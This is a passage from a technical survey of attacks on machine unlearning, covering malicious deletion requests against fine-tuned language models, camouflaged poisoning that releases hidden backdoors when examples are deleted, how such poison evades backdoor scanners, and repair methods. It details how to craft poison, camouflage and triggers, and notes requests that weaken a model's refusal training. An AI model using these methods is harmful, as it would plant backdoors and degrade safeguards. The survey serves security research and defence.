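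Requests to delete altered examples and requests to delete selected ones were both tested on two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on the SST-2 sentences about films. The operator unlearned 1% to 5% of the data by gradient ascent. Both kinds of request were more effective than random requests, and altered examples consistently did more harm than selected ones. On one of the models, at 5%, the altered request succeeded about three times as often as one with a random sequence of tokens. In one successful case, the attacked model called a negative sentence positive and quoted the word "superior" from it as evidence.

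Several choices in the setup favour the attacker. The experiment used only 20 target sentences. The white-box attacker could select from the whole training set, whereas a real user could delete only their own records. The learning rate for unlearning was 10 to 15 times the rate for fine-tuning, so the operator's updates were unusually aggressive.

In the black-box test, the attacker prepared deletion requests using a substitute model and Twitter messages, then submitted them to a model trained on SST-2. Two transfers between different models scored 0.85 and 0.94, measured as fractions of the best result in the comparison. The attack therefore seems to lose little effectiveness when the models differ, but these relative scores don't show how often it succeeded. None of the requested messages had been in the target model's training set, so an operator who checked requests against training records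 would reject them all.

The same selection method can damage ordinary language models. On TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, Mistral-7B lost nearly all of its ability to answer the targeted questions after unlearning selected examples with RMU. Unlearning randomly chosen examples reduced its score by only about 38%. Another version of the attack spoils a reasoning model's written reasoning but leaves its final answers correct, so a test that grades only the answers would not detect the damage.

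### Requests that name facts instead of records

Some unlearning services for language models might accept the name of a person, company or concept in a deletion request, instead of a training record. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* describes an attack on such a service. The attacker wants the model to forget a target but can't request its removal, so they request the removal of other entities that the model represents similarly.

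To choose which removable entities to target for deletion, the attacker compares the model's internal activations for different names. These activations tend to point in similar directions for all names, so the attacker first rescales them to remove the common pattern. The attacker then picks entities whose activations still align closely with the target's, but leaves out those that overlap with almost everything, because removing them would damage the model too broadly.

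The experiments covered general facts, medical terms and terms for demographic groups, with two models and two unlearning methods. A separate language model graded answers from 0 to 1. On average, the attack lowered the score for targets by 0.33 and the score for unrelated entities by 0.08. Requests of the same size for random entities lowered these scores by 0.05 and 0.03. In the most severe case, the score for the demographic terms fell from 0.85 to 0.28, a larger drop than for the entities in the request.

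The comparison with random requests supports the idea that overlapping representations cause the damage, but doesn't prove it. The researchers matched the two kinds of request by size but not by how thoroughly the model forgot the entities in them. If the model forgot the random entities less thoroughly, that could explain part of the difference in damage.

An attacker without access to the model can search for overlaps in another model from the same family. Compared with direct access, the attack was weaker in most tests with a three-billion-parameter substitute but sometimes did more damage with a 14-billion-parameter one. The attacker also had up to 100,000 removable entities to choose from, far more than any person could claim as their own data. If an operator accepted only requests about the requester, the attacker would have very few choices.

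The proposed defence checks each request for overlaps with a list of protected entities, then retrains the model to restore those entities while keeping the requested ones suppressed. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average score for the attack's targets from 0.42 to 0.78, compared with 0.84 before the attack. But it repaired the damage partly by undoing the deletion, as the score for the entities that the operator was supposed to remove also rose, from 0.40 to 0.56.

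Unlearning requests can also target a model's safety training. In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, Song, Kim and colleagues show that seemingly legitimate requests can weaken a language model's learned refusal of harmful instructions.

### A rule that only verified training records may be deleted

Suppose an operator unlearns only the stored training record and never the copy a user submits. A user could identify the record by an account or upload number, which avoids the problem of recompressed images. The table applies this rule to the main attacks, assuming the operator also checks who contributed each record.

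| Request | Does the attack survive the rule? |
|---|---|
| Altered images (Huang and colleagues) | No; the operator never uses the altered pixels |
| Training examples with added tokens (Chen and colleagues) | No; the added tokens are not in the stored record |
| Selected genuine examples | Yes, but the attacker can choose only from their own contributions |
| Condensed data (Ma and colleagues) | Yes; the attacker requests exactly what they contributed |
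| Altered features in federated learning (FedMUA) | Probably, because the server can't inspect the clients' records |
| Names of overlapping entities | The rule doesn't apply directly, because the request names no record |

Under the rule, AdvUA still works to the extent that it requests deletion of the attacker's own genuine records. The rule blocks the most damaging attack on image classifiers, in which altering ten pictures was enough to make a CIFAR-10 model almost useless. It does little against a contributor who has many records to choose from or who prepared data for the attack in advance.

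Retraining would probably limit the damage from both requests, since neither leaves poison in the retain set. An operator who keeps the update that needs less compute can test the model afterwards, as with the graph attack. Testing each class separately would catch the large accuracy losses that Huang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues report, but not a backdoor or a loss of robustness.

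## Poison that stays hidden until other examples are deleted

Camouflaged poisoning works even when the operator deletes only verified records and retrains from scratch each time, which protects against many of the attacks described so far. The attacker plants poison examples that push the model towards a chosen error, along with camouflage examples that counteract them. The trained model behaves normally until the operator deletes the camouflage at the attacker's request, and then it makes the chosen error.

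Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced the attack in *Hidden Poison* (2022) and presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. They imagine a social media platform whose model sorts images into safe and unsafe. An attacker could plant poison that makes the model label one explicit picture of a politician as safe, then trigger it by deleting the camouflage shortly before an election. Attackers have little control over the timing of ordinary poison because it takes effect as soon as the operator deploys the model.

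### How the camouflage cancels the poison

Let $g_0$, $g_P$ and $g_C$ be the summed loss gradients of the ordinary examples, the poison and the camouflage. One step of training on all three groups is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_0 + g_P + g_C)$$

If $g_C = -g_P$ at every step, the model trains exactly as it would on the ordinary examples alone. Deleting the camouflage leaves $g_0 + g_P$, so the poison has its full effect.

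The cancellation is exact in one simple case. Suppose the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the loss is −y f(x, θ), where f is the model's output. The attacker adds a second copy of every poisoned image with the opposite label. The two losses, −y f and +y f, sum to zero for any parameters θ, so their gradients cancel too. However, few classifiers use this loss, and an operator can easily search for images that appear with both labels.

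The attacker doesn't need the gradients to cancel completely. Let a be the gradient of the loss on the target image when it carries the wrong label. The camouflage only has to cancel the part of the poison's gradient that lies along a:

$$a^\top g_C \approx -\,a^\top g_P$$

For example, take a = (1, 0), $g_P$ = (3, 1) and $g_C$ = (−3, 2). The planted gradients add up to (0, 3), which moves the model but, to a first approximation, doesn't change its output on the target. Without the camouflage, only (3, 1) remains, and its component of 3 along a changes that output.

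Di and colleagues compute both groups by gradient matching. To make a model classify a particular picture of a deer, the target, as a bird, they alter pictures of birds until the pictures' gradient matches the target's gradient with the label "bird". They then train a model on the poisoned data and alter pictures of other deer until the pictures' gradient on that model matches the target's gradient with the label "deer". Every planted image keeps its true label, and no pixel value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

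### Why exact unlearning releases the attack

Exact unlearning can't stop this attack, because the poison is still in the retain set. A certificate doesn't help either. Suppose that a model retrained on the retain set misclassifies the target with probability q. The inequality that defines certified removal then implies

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model misclassifies the target}] \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(q - \delta)$$

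If q is 0.8, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.0001, the attack succeeds at least 72% of the time. A stricter certificate, with smaller ε and δ, raises this minimum.

### Results for single images

In their main experiments, Di and colleagues altered 300 CIFAR-10 training images (0.6%) to serve as poison and another 300 to serve as camouflage. The attacker knew the network's design and could compute gradients on a trained copy. The operator deleted the camouflage by retraining the network from scratch without it. Di and colleagues tested each network five times and checked the camouflage only in the runs where the poison worked.

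| Network | Target misclassified after deletion | Of those, target classified correctly before deletion | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The whole attack succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. For the first four networks, average accuracy on other images stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change.

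Hiding the poison was harder than making it work. In another test on ResNet-18, 1% camouflage hid 1% poison in 80% of the runs where the poison worked, but hid 1.5% poison in only 20%. Random flips and rotations of the training images, which usually weaken crafted examples, reduced the poison's success rate from 100% to 60% but raised the camouflage's from 20% to 100%, so the whole attack worked more often.

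Di and colleagues argue that attacks with low success rates are still dangerous, because an attacker can prepare several versions, test them privately and submit one that works. With ten independent attempts that each have a 20% chance, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time. But each run in their experiments used a different target image, so the success rates combine easy and hard targets. Repeated attempts on one hard target might help much less.

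Larger images required far more planted data. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the researchers altered about 13% of the training set, and accuracy varied by up to seven points. They also tried one approximate method, amnesiac unlearning, which stores the parameter updates made during training and subtracts those that involved the deleted examples. The poison worked in 40% of runs, and the camouflage hid it in all of those. However, accuracy after the deletion was only about 76%, compared with 91% for a clean model, and an operator would surely notice the difference.

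### From one image to a backdoor

The same design can hide a backdoor, and the camouflage is then easier to make. The poison images carry the trigger and the attacker's label, while the camouflage images carry the trigger and their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) developed an early version in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*. *BadFU* (2025) extends the idea to federated learning, where a malicious client trains on both kinds of image and later asks the server to unlearn the camouflage.

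*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) uses influence functions to strengthen the camouflage. The attacker can't see the operator's model but has similar data, which in the experiments was a tenth of the original training set. The attacker fine-tunes a public network on this data as a surrogate, then uses Koh and Liang's formula for altered features to find the direction in which to change each camouflage image so that the surrogate's loss on the poison rises. No pixel value changes by more than 2 on the 255-point scale.

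Huang, Mao and Zhong planted 600 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 200 camouflage images, using a small patch as the trigger. The model put 21.9% of triggered inputs in the attacker's class before the deletion, and 100% after the operator deleted the camouflage and retrained. Two approximate unlearning methods raised the rate to only 80.4% and 83.6%, so exact unlearning helped the attacker most. With Zhang, Sun and colleagues' simpler camouflage, the rate was 36.7% before deletion and also 100% after retraining. The influence calculation therefore hides the poison better but doesn't increase its final effect under exact unlearning.

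A backdoor gradually fades as a model keeps training on new data, but camouflage can also make it last longer. In Huang, Mao and Zhong's tests, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% about 20 passes through the data after the attacker stopped adding poison. Unlearning the camouflage strengthened the fading backdoor and kept the rate above 50% for about 80 passes.

### Camouflage without access to a model

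The attack in *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) requires only some images and a trigger, with no surrogate model or extra data. The attacker makes camouflage images by adding slight random noise to images with the trigger and keeping their correct labels. The default is five camouflage images for every poisoned one.

The experiments covered four triggers on four image datasets, and the operator used exact unlearning. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average success rate was 99.1% with poison alone, 17.9% with camouflage added and 99.3% after the camouflage was deleted. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding rates were 95.7%, 9.2% and 93.8%.

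The noise seems to contribute little. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, making the noise a hundred times weaker raised the attack's success rate before deletion only from 17.7% to 20.6%. The correct labels probably account for most of the camouflage's effect, so even a very unsophisticated attacker could make usable camouflage.

The disadvantage is that the attacker must supply a lot of data. Depending on the trigger, the poison equals 1% to 10% of the clean training set, so with five camouflage examples for each poison example, the camouflage equals 5% to 50%. For the trigger that needs the most poison, the attacker would supply more than a third of all the training data.

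### Two generators and correct labels

ReVeil and the main version of UBA-Inf give the poison wrong labels, which a human reviewer could notice. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method in which every planted image keeps its true label. The attacker needs similar data and a surrogate model close to the operator's.

The method trains two neural networks, called generators, that alter images. The trigger generator adds a faint pattern, different for each image. It is trained so that the surrogate classifies the triggered images correctly before a simulated deletion and assigns them to the attacker's class afterwards. It is also trained so that a clean model still classifies these images correctly. Otherwise it might produce ordinary adversarial examples, which fool a model without any poison.

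The camouflage generator applies the cancellation idea directly. Let $g_b$ be the gradient for an image with the trigger and the attacker's label, and $g_c$ the gradient for its camouflaged version with the true label. One term of the generator's loss is

$$1 + \cos(g_c, g_b)$$

which is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. In each round, the attacker trains the surrogate, simulates the deletion and updates both generators, holding the resulting models fixed.

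The table compares the backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 when the operator uses exact unlearning. The figures for ReVeil are averages over four triggers.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Poison | Camouflage | Success before deletion | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBA-Inf | Similar data and a public pretrained network | 1.2% | 0.4% | 21.9% | 100% |
| ReVeil | Own images and a trigger | 1–10% | 5–50% | 17.9% | 99.3% |
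| Two generators | Similar data and a surrogate close to the operator's model | 1% | 3% | 8.9% | 89.0% |

The two-generator attack hides best, but part of its success after deletion seems to come from an update that overshoots. The attacker deletes only 250 of about 1,500 camouflage images. With a first-order update, which is an ascent step on the deleted images, the success rate rose from 12.7% to 87.9%, whereas a model trained on the poison without camouflage had a rate of only 60.7%. Accuracy on clean images also fell from 93.4% to 83.2%, although deleting 250 random images from a clean model lowered it almost as much, to 86.3%.

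As a control, Zhao, Li and colleagues had the operator unlearn the unaltered originals of the 250 camouflage images. The success rate rose to only 36.8%, so most of the effect depends on the camouflage.

The 89.0% success rate after exact unlearning with SISA is harder to explain. Retraining leaves about 1,250 camouflage images in the data, yet in a separate test 1,000 were enough to hold the success rate at 21.8%. That test used a single model instead of SISA's shards, but this hardly seems enough to explain the difference. The paper doesn't address the discrepancy.

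### Backdoors made by deleting ordinary examples

In *Hidden Poison* and its successors, the attacker creates examples specifically to be deleted. In the first version of the attack in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, the attacker searches for a faint trigger and a set of their own images whose deletion makes the model respond to that trigger, without planting any poison. For this search, the attacker needs the model's parameters and the unlearning algorithm, or a substitute model trained on the real model's predictions.

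On CIFAR-10 with a first-order update, an attacker who had contributed 10% of the training data reached a success rate of 72.3% by deleting 2.1% of the training set. An attacker who had contributed half of the data reached 92.3% by deleting 4.1%, but accuracy fell from 91.0% to 78.9%. An attacker who used a substitute model and had contributed 40% of the data reached success rates from 22% to 65%, depending on the two networks' designs.

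Deleting random images and using a random trigger gave a rate of about 2%. This comparison changes both the deleted images and the trigger, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the deletion. A trigger optimised against a model might cause errors without any deletion, as adversarial examples do. The experiments also didn't test this version against exact unlearning. A model retrained after the deletion would have learned only from unaltered images, so there is little reason to expect a planted backdoor in it.

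A second version adds a small amount of correctly labelled poison. With 1% poison, the backdoor was poorly hidden, working on 37.4% of triggered inputs before any deletion. After an attacker with half of the data deleted a chosen 3.9% of the training set, it worked on 86.3%. After random deletions of the same size, it worked on 26.7%.

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes a related attack called UNCLEAN. It spreads a weak trigger signal over several classes during training, then strengthens it by having the operator unlearn unaltered examples. Zhao, Li and colleagues say these examples are the clean originals of the poisoned images, and that the attacker need not have submitted them for training. If operators deleted only verified training records, they would block requests to unlearn images that were never in the training set. When Zhao, Li and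 colleagues restricted the attack to images in the training set, its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 21.3% to 39.5% with a first-order update, and from 15.8% to 76.7% with SISA.

### Checks before the deletion

Backdoor scanners look for the behaviour that camouflage suppresses. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to inputs that makes the model assign them to a given class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the model probably has a backdoor. For ReVeil's patch trigger on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's anomaly score was above the alarm threshold of 2 with one camouflage image per poisoned image (2.12), but below it with three (1.77). Another detector, Beatrix, gave a score of 7.01 with four camouflage images per poisoned image, below its threshold of 7.38. The last two scores are only just below the thresholds, so slightly lower thresholds might have caught the backdoor,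 but with more false alarms.

Searching the training data is not much more effective. Huang, Mao and Zhong tried three filters on their poison. Two found only about 10% of it, and the third found at most about 30%. Di and colleagues compared their planted images with clean ones in the network's feature space, and the distances looked similar, though they show this for only one successful attack. In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, two detectors of poisoned data failed to stop the version of the attack that uses poison.

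Repairing the model before the deletion offers little protection. In the UBA-Inf experiments, fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8.2%, but an approximate deletion of the camouflage then raised it to 80.4%. If the operator deletes the camouflage by retraining instead, the repair is lost, because training starts again on data that still contain the poison.

### Checks on the deletion request

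Zhang, Sun and colleagues proposed two ways to recognise a malicious request. One measures how uncertain the model's predictions are for the examples in the request, since camouflage may be harder to classify than ordinary data. The other, for SISA, measures how much predictions for an example differ between models trained on different shards.

Huang, Mao and Zhong tested the uncertainty check at a setting that rejects one in ten clean examples. With retraining, their attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 73.2%, compared with 100% without the check. With three shards, the shard check cut the success rate on traffic signs from 100% to 1.7%, but the rate on CIFAR-10 was still 92.1%. With five shards, the rate on traffic signs was 55.4%.

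Rejecting a tenth of honest data is hard to reconcile with a right to erasure. A more reasonable response to a suspicious request would be to inspect the contributor's other data and test the updated model with extra care.

### Screening the model again

Deleting the camouflage also removes the attacker's protection against backdoor scanners. Huang, Mao and Zhong ran three scanners on CIFAR-10 models after the deletion. When the trigger was a patch and the operator had retrained the model, all three detected the backdoor. Fine-tuning then reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 10%. After the two approximate updates, only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor.

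A better trigger can defeat this second check. The researchers repeated the test with Narcissus, a trigger optimised to resemble the attacker's chosen class. None of the scanners detected it after retraining or after either approximate update. Fine-tuning the retrained model only reduced the trigger's success rate from 96.3% to 90.5%. Scanning after deletion is therefore about as effective as scanning for the same trigger used without camouflage.

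There is less evidence about the other attacks. Alam and colleagues ran their three detectors only while the camouflage was in place. For the two-generator attack, Zhao, Li and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data. After the deletion, it could not remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. They also tested STRIP, which blends each input with clean images and flags the input if the predictions vary unusually little. On CIFAR-10, triggered and clean inputs gave similar results. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the predictions for triggered inputs varied more than usual after the deletion, so a check that also flagged unusually high variation might have done better. Zhao, Li and colleagues did not try Neural Cleanse or any other scanner that reconstructs a trigger.

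Scanners of this kind can't detect the single-image attack, because it has no trigger. An operator could run recent inputs through the old and new models and inspect the predictions that changed. This would catch the attack only if those inputs included the target or a very similar input, and an attacker can wait to upload the target until after the check.

Huang, Mao and Zhong consider scanning after every deletion too slow. An operator who collects deletion requests and retrains on a schedule needs to scan each new model only once, before it replaces the old one. The scan before the first release is still necessary, because an attacker can also use deletion to hide the evidence. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes revocable backdoors, which are active until the attacker removes them through unlearning, so a scan after that deletion happens when the attack is already over.

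If a scan finds a backdoor after a deletion, the operator can keep the old model only temporarily, because it is still influenced by data that someone has asked to have erased. The operator also has to find and remove the poison in the retain set. As with DDPA, tracing the contributor helps only if the attacker didn't spread the planted data over several accounts.

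## Poison that remains after unlearning

An operator who has found poison in the training data still has to remove its effect from the model. Retraining on the other examples does this if the operator has found all of the poison. Researchers often suggest unlearning as a way to get the same result with much less computation. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight approximate unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method the complete set of poisoned examples, but none could remove every kind of poison.

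### A poison for measuring unlearning

Three of the four kinds of poison were existing attacks. Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack described earlier, makes an image classifier misclassify one chosen picture. Gradient Cancelling lowers the classifier's accuracy on all pictures. For language, the researchers trained GPT-2 to judge film reviews and planted a backdoor by giving wrong labels to the 355 training reviews that mention Disney.

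The fourth kind, Gaussian poison, does no noticeable harm and serves only to measure what a model has kept. The researchers add random noise ξ to some training images, drawing each pixel's noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and keep a record of it. After training, they take the original image without the noise and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The image's score is

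$$G = \frac{g^\top \xi}{\sigma\,\|g\|}$$

If the model never trained on the noise, g can't depend on it, and G follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on the noisy image has a low loss on that image, so moving from the original image towards the noisy one tends to lower the loss, which makes the mean of G negative.

In one classifier trained on 750 noisy CIFAR-10 images, the mean score was −0.346, compared with 0.013 for fresh noise the model had never seen. After one of the unlearning methods it was −0.234, which means much of the noise's influence remained. The effect on any single image is tiny, because each image has 3,072 numbers and a score of −0.346 therefore means the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the noise is only about −0.006. But chance alone would rarely move the mean of 750 scores by more than 0.07.

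The test needs only one training run, whereas other sensitive tests need hundreds of extra models for comparison. Researchers also know in advance what score perfect unlearning would give, so they don't have to retrain a model to find out.

Most papers on unlearning use a simpler membership test, which classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Most of the eight methods seemed to work well by that test. However, the test could hardly be used to identify the training images even before unlearning, so passing it is very weak evidence that a method worked.

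### What the methods left behind

Pawelczyk and colleagues limited each method to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The table covers six of the methods on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The detection rate is the share of 750 noisy images that the Gaussian test detects when set to wrongly flag 1% of fresh noise, so perfect unlearning would give 1%. The last column comes from a separate test with 1,250 images poisoned by Gradient Cancelling.

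| Method | Detection rate, Gaussian poison | Accuracy, Gaussian poison | Accuracy, Gradient Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | — | 69.6% |
| Further training on the retain set | 2.8% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| Further training of the last three layers only | 2.7% | 90.2% | 63.8% |
| Last three layers retrained from scratch | 2.6% | 88.8% | 43.3% |
| Further training with added noise | 1.5% | 87.3% | 10% |
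| Further training combined with ascent (NegGrad+) | 2.4% | 85.0% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% | 10% |
| Full retraining | 1.0% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

Further training on the retain set had no effect on the Gaussian poison, but it recovered about 17 of the nearly 20 points of accuracy lost to Gradient Cancelling. Updating only the last layers increased that loss, probably because the poison's effect remained in the earlier layers. Adding noise during further training came closest to removing the Gaussian poison but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The same method lowered the other classifier's accuracy to chance level for ten classes.

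The table leaves out SCRUB, which trains the model to keep its old predictions on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set. SCRUB raised accuracy after the Gradient Cancelling attack to 84.2%, although the researchers write that it fails completely against this kind of poison. The table also leaves out Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks selected parameters. The researchers tried many settings, and none removed the Gaussian poison.

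Gradient ascent was somewhat effective against Witches' Brew, but it lowered accuracy by well over ten points. Most other methods kept the model accurate but left the attack in place. There is less evidence here than for the other attacks, because Witches' Brew worked on only about 30% of the 100 pictures the researchers targeted, and there was nothing to unlearn for the rest.

The methods behaved differently on GPT-2, where retraining the last layers from scratch left the model unable to give any judgement, and its accuracy fell to zero. The Gaussian test is also much weaker on text. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected only 11.9% of the poisoned reviews before any unlearning, so it would be hard to tell whether a method had removed the little signal there was.

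*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, also gave the methods all the poisoned examples, and similarly found that accuracy could be good while the attack still worked. After an attack that changed the labels of thousands of CIFAR-10 images, four methods improved test accuracy but left the attack's success rate high. Two others preserved accuracy, but the success rate stayed close to 100%. An operator who checked only accuracy could easily have thought that these methods had worked.

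### Why the methods fail

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the parameters further than ordinary examples do, so an unlearning method with little computing time may stop before undoing the change. In their logistic regression on features from a clean network, removing 384 poisoned examples shifted the parameters much more than removing 384 random ones.

They also suggest that poison moves the model in directions in which clean data don't move it. Peinemann and colleagues studied an extreme case, the backdoor in an unused direction. In a linear classifier, clean examples have zero gradient along that direction, so during training on the retain set, only weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step, would reduce the backdoor. At the settings that Pawelczyk and colleagues used for further training, 10,000 steps would shrink it by about 5%.

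The paper's evidence for this explanation comes from a linear regression on 10,000 synthetic examples, where the clean data's gradients were nearly at right angles to the correction that would have removed the poison. But this experiment used poison from Gradient Cancelling, the kind that further training handled best in the image classifier. The result may not hold for deep networks, or it may apply mainly to other kinds of poison.

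The explanation also doesn't cover methods that use the poisoned examples' own gradients. NegGrad+ does this, but the researchers gave the forget set a weight of only 0.001. That weight was too small to remove the Gaussian poison, yet the same method ruined the classifier poisoned by Gradient Cancelling. The researchers set no limit on the pixel changes in that attack, so the poisoned images may have had very large gradients. If so, a single weight is unlikely to suit both kinds of poison, much as a single step size doesn't suit directions of very different curvature.

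### When some of the poison is still missing

An operator who inspects a random sample of the training data will usually find only part of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) gave its name to the task of repairing a model in this situation. The repaired model should be compared with one trained without any of the poison, which the operator cannot produce. Retraining on the retain set is no longer the right standard, because the retain set still contains poison, as it does after a camouflage attack.

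Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor in 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, by turning a few corner pixels white and changing the labels. Retraining without the identified images did not help when less than 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. Even at 80%, the remaining 100 poisoned images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to keep the backdoor from being removed. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly below 80% identification.

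Failing to find every bad example matters less for some other errors. When the researchers swapped the labels of half the cat and dog images, each group of mislabelled images they found improved the retrained model. A backdoor is harder to weaken gradually because a model can learn it from a few consistent examples.

SSD was the only method that removed the backdoor when the researchers had found just 10% of the poison, or 50 images. It gives each parameter an importance score, based on the square of the loss gradient for that parameter. Let $F_i$ be parameter i's importance for the forget set and $D_i$ its importance for the training data as a whole. If $F_i/D_i$ is above a chosen threshold, SSD replaces the parameter with

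$$\theta_i \;\leftarrow\; \min\!\left(1,\; b\,\frac{D_i}{F_i}\right)\theta_i$$

where b sets the strength. With b at 1, a parameter that is 800 times as important for the forget set shrinks to 1/800 of its value. Because the poisoned images share a trigger, a few of them are enough to identify the parameters that respond to it.

In the model with the backdoor, a few parameters had ratios as high as 800. No ratio reached 200 in the model with swapped labels, and SSD did not correct any of that model's confusion between cats and dogs. This fits the researchers' view that the trigger depends on a few parameters and the confusion on many. It may also explain why SSD failed against Gaussian poison, in which every image has different noise. Even where SSD worked, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

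Potion (Schoepf et al., 2024) tries to reduce this side effect with two changes to SSD. It makes the choice of which parameters to shrink less sensitive to outliers, to avoid shrinking ones the model needs. It also searches for suitable settings automatically, using the trade-off between removing the trigger and protecting the rest of the model. Operators would struggle to choose these settings themselves because they don't know how much poison has gone undetected and can't trust the retain set as a clean reference.

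Potion healed 93.72% of the poison by Schoepf and colleagues' measure, compared with 40.68% for full retraining without the identified examples. Retraining is easy to beat here because the model relearns the trigger from the undiscovered poison. The result is still useful to an operator who has found a few examples of a backdoor, but Potion relies on being able to single out the parameters that the trigger affects.

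### Tracing poison from a wrong prediction

Sometimes the operator has not identified any poisoned training examples and has only seen the model make a suspicious mistake. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses that mistake to find the poison. An ordinary influence function can rank training examples by their effect on the wrong prediction, but in deep networks these rankings often miss the poison or include too many clean examples.

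Δ-Influence looks at how the influence changes instead. It first computes every training example's influence on the misclassified image with the label the model gave it. It then gives the image a random label, alters it by blurring, rotating or recolouring, and computes the influences again:

$$\Delta_i = \text{influence of } i \text{ on the altered image} \;-\; \text{influence of } i \text{ on the original}$$

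The alteration breaks the link between the poison and the wrong label, so the influence of poisoned examples falls sharply, while that of clean examples shows no consistent trend. Because a single alteration gives many false alarms, the method repeats the comparison with several alterations and flags an example only if its influence falls far enough in nearly all of them. The operator then unlearns the flagged examples.

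The researchers tested three attacks on ResNet-18. The frequency trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and the patch trigger is a small mark in the corner. The table shows how much of the poison the method found and how many of the flagged examples were poisoned.

| Attack | Poison found, CIFAR-10 | Flagged examples that were poison, CIFAR-10 | Poison found, CIFAR-100 | Flagged examples that were poison, CIFAR-100 |
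|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger | 100% | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Patch trigger | 99.1% | 17.6% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

After the model was retrained without the flagged examples, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases, compared with three cases for the best of the five other detection methods. However, the method raised many false alarms. To find all 500 images with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-10, it flagged about 3,800 images, most of them clean. Removing the clean images had little effect on the retrained model's accuracy, but such an imprecise filter would be a poor basis for accusing a contributor of an attack.

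The most surprising result came from the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10. The method found only about 97 of the 500 poisoned images, yet removing all the examples it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When the researchers instead removed only the other 403 poisoned images, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that a few poisoned images cause nearly all of the attack's effect. But the flagged examples also included about 2,800 clean images, some of which may have helped cause the wrong prediction. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would have distinguished between these explanations.

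Li and colleagues also tried replacing retraining with updates that need less compute. Further training on the remaining data removed the poison about as well as full retraining. SCRUB and SSD reduced accuracy much more, because these methods also targeted the clean images that the detector had wrongly flagged.

Li and colleagues' success with further training is hard to reconcile with Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that it fails against Witches' Brew even when the operator knows every poisoned example. The two groups used different amounts of poison and different unlearning code, and Li and colleagues also removed thousands of clean images. Neither group tested which difference matters. An operator should therefore check the suspicious prediction after the update rather than assume further training has corrected it.

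Searching for poison works better when it starts from several misclassified images. On Imagenette, with a patch trigger, using five images instead of one raised the share of flagged examples that were poison from 49.0% to 66.7%. Using ten raised it only to 67.2%. Starting from a poisoned training image was less reliable. On CIFAR-10, a search from a known Witches' Brew example found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded every time.

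The method can begin only after someone notices an error. That may be soon enough for a backdoor that an attacker uses repeatedly, but not for an attack that needs to misclassify just one picture once.

### Repair without the training data

More recent work drops the need for the original training data. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume that the operator knows what kind of corruption to expect, such as a particular trigger, and can make new examples of it. Their method, CUTS, briefly trains the poisoned model on these examples, which makes the backdoor stronger. The change in the parameters gives an estimate of the direction in which the poison moved the model, and the method then moves the model the opposite way:

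$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - a\,(\theta_{\text{stronger}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the poisoned model and $\theta_{\text{stronger}}$ is the model with the strengthened backdoor. For a trigger, the method picks the smallest value of $a$ that brings the attack's success rate on the new examples to 1% or less.

This relies on clean and poisoned data having roughly separate, additive effects on the parameters. Earlier work found this for some pretrained networks, but it is not guaranteed. If the two effects overlap, subtracting more of the estimated direction also removes more of what the model learned from clean data.

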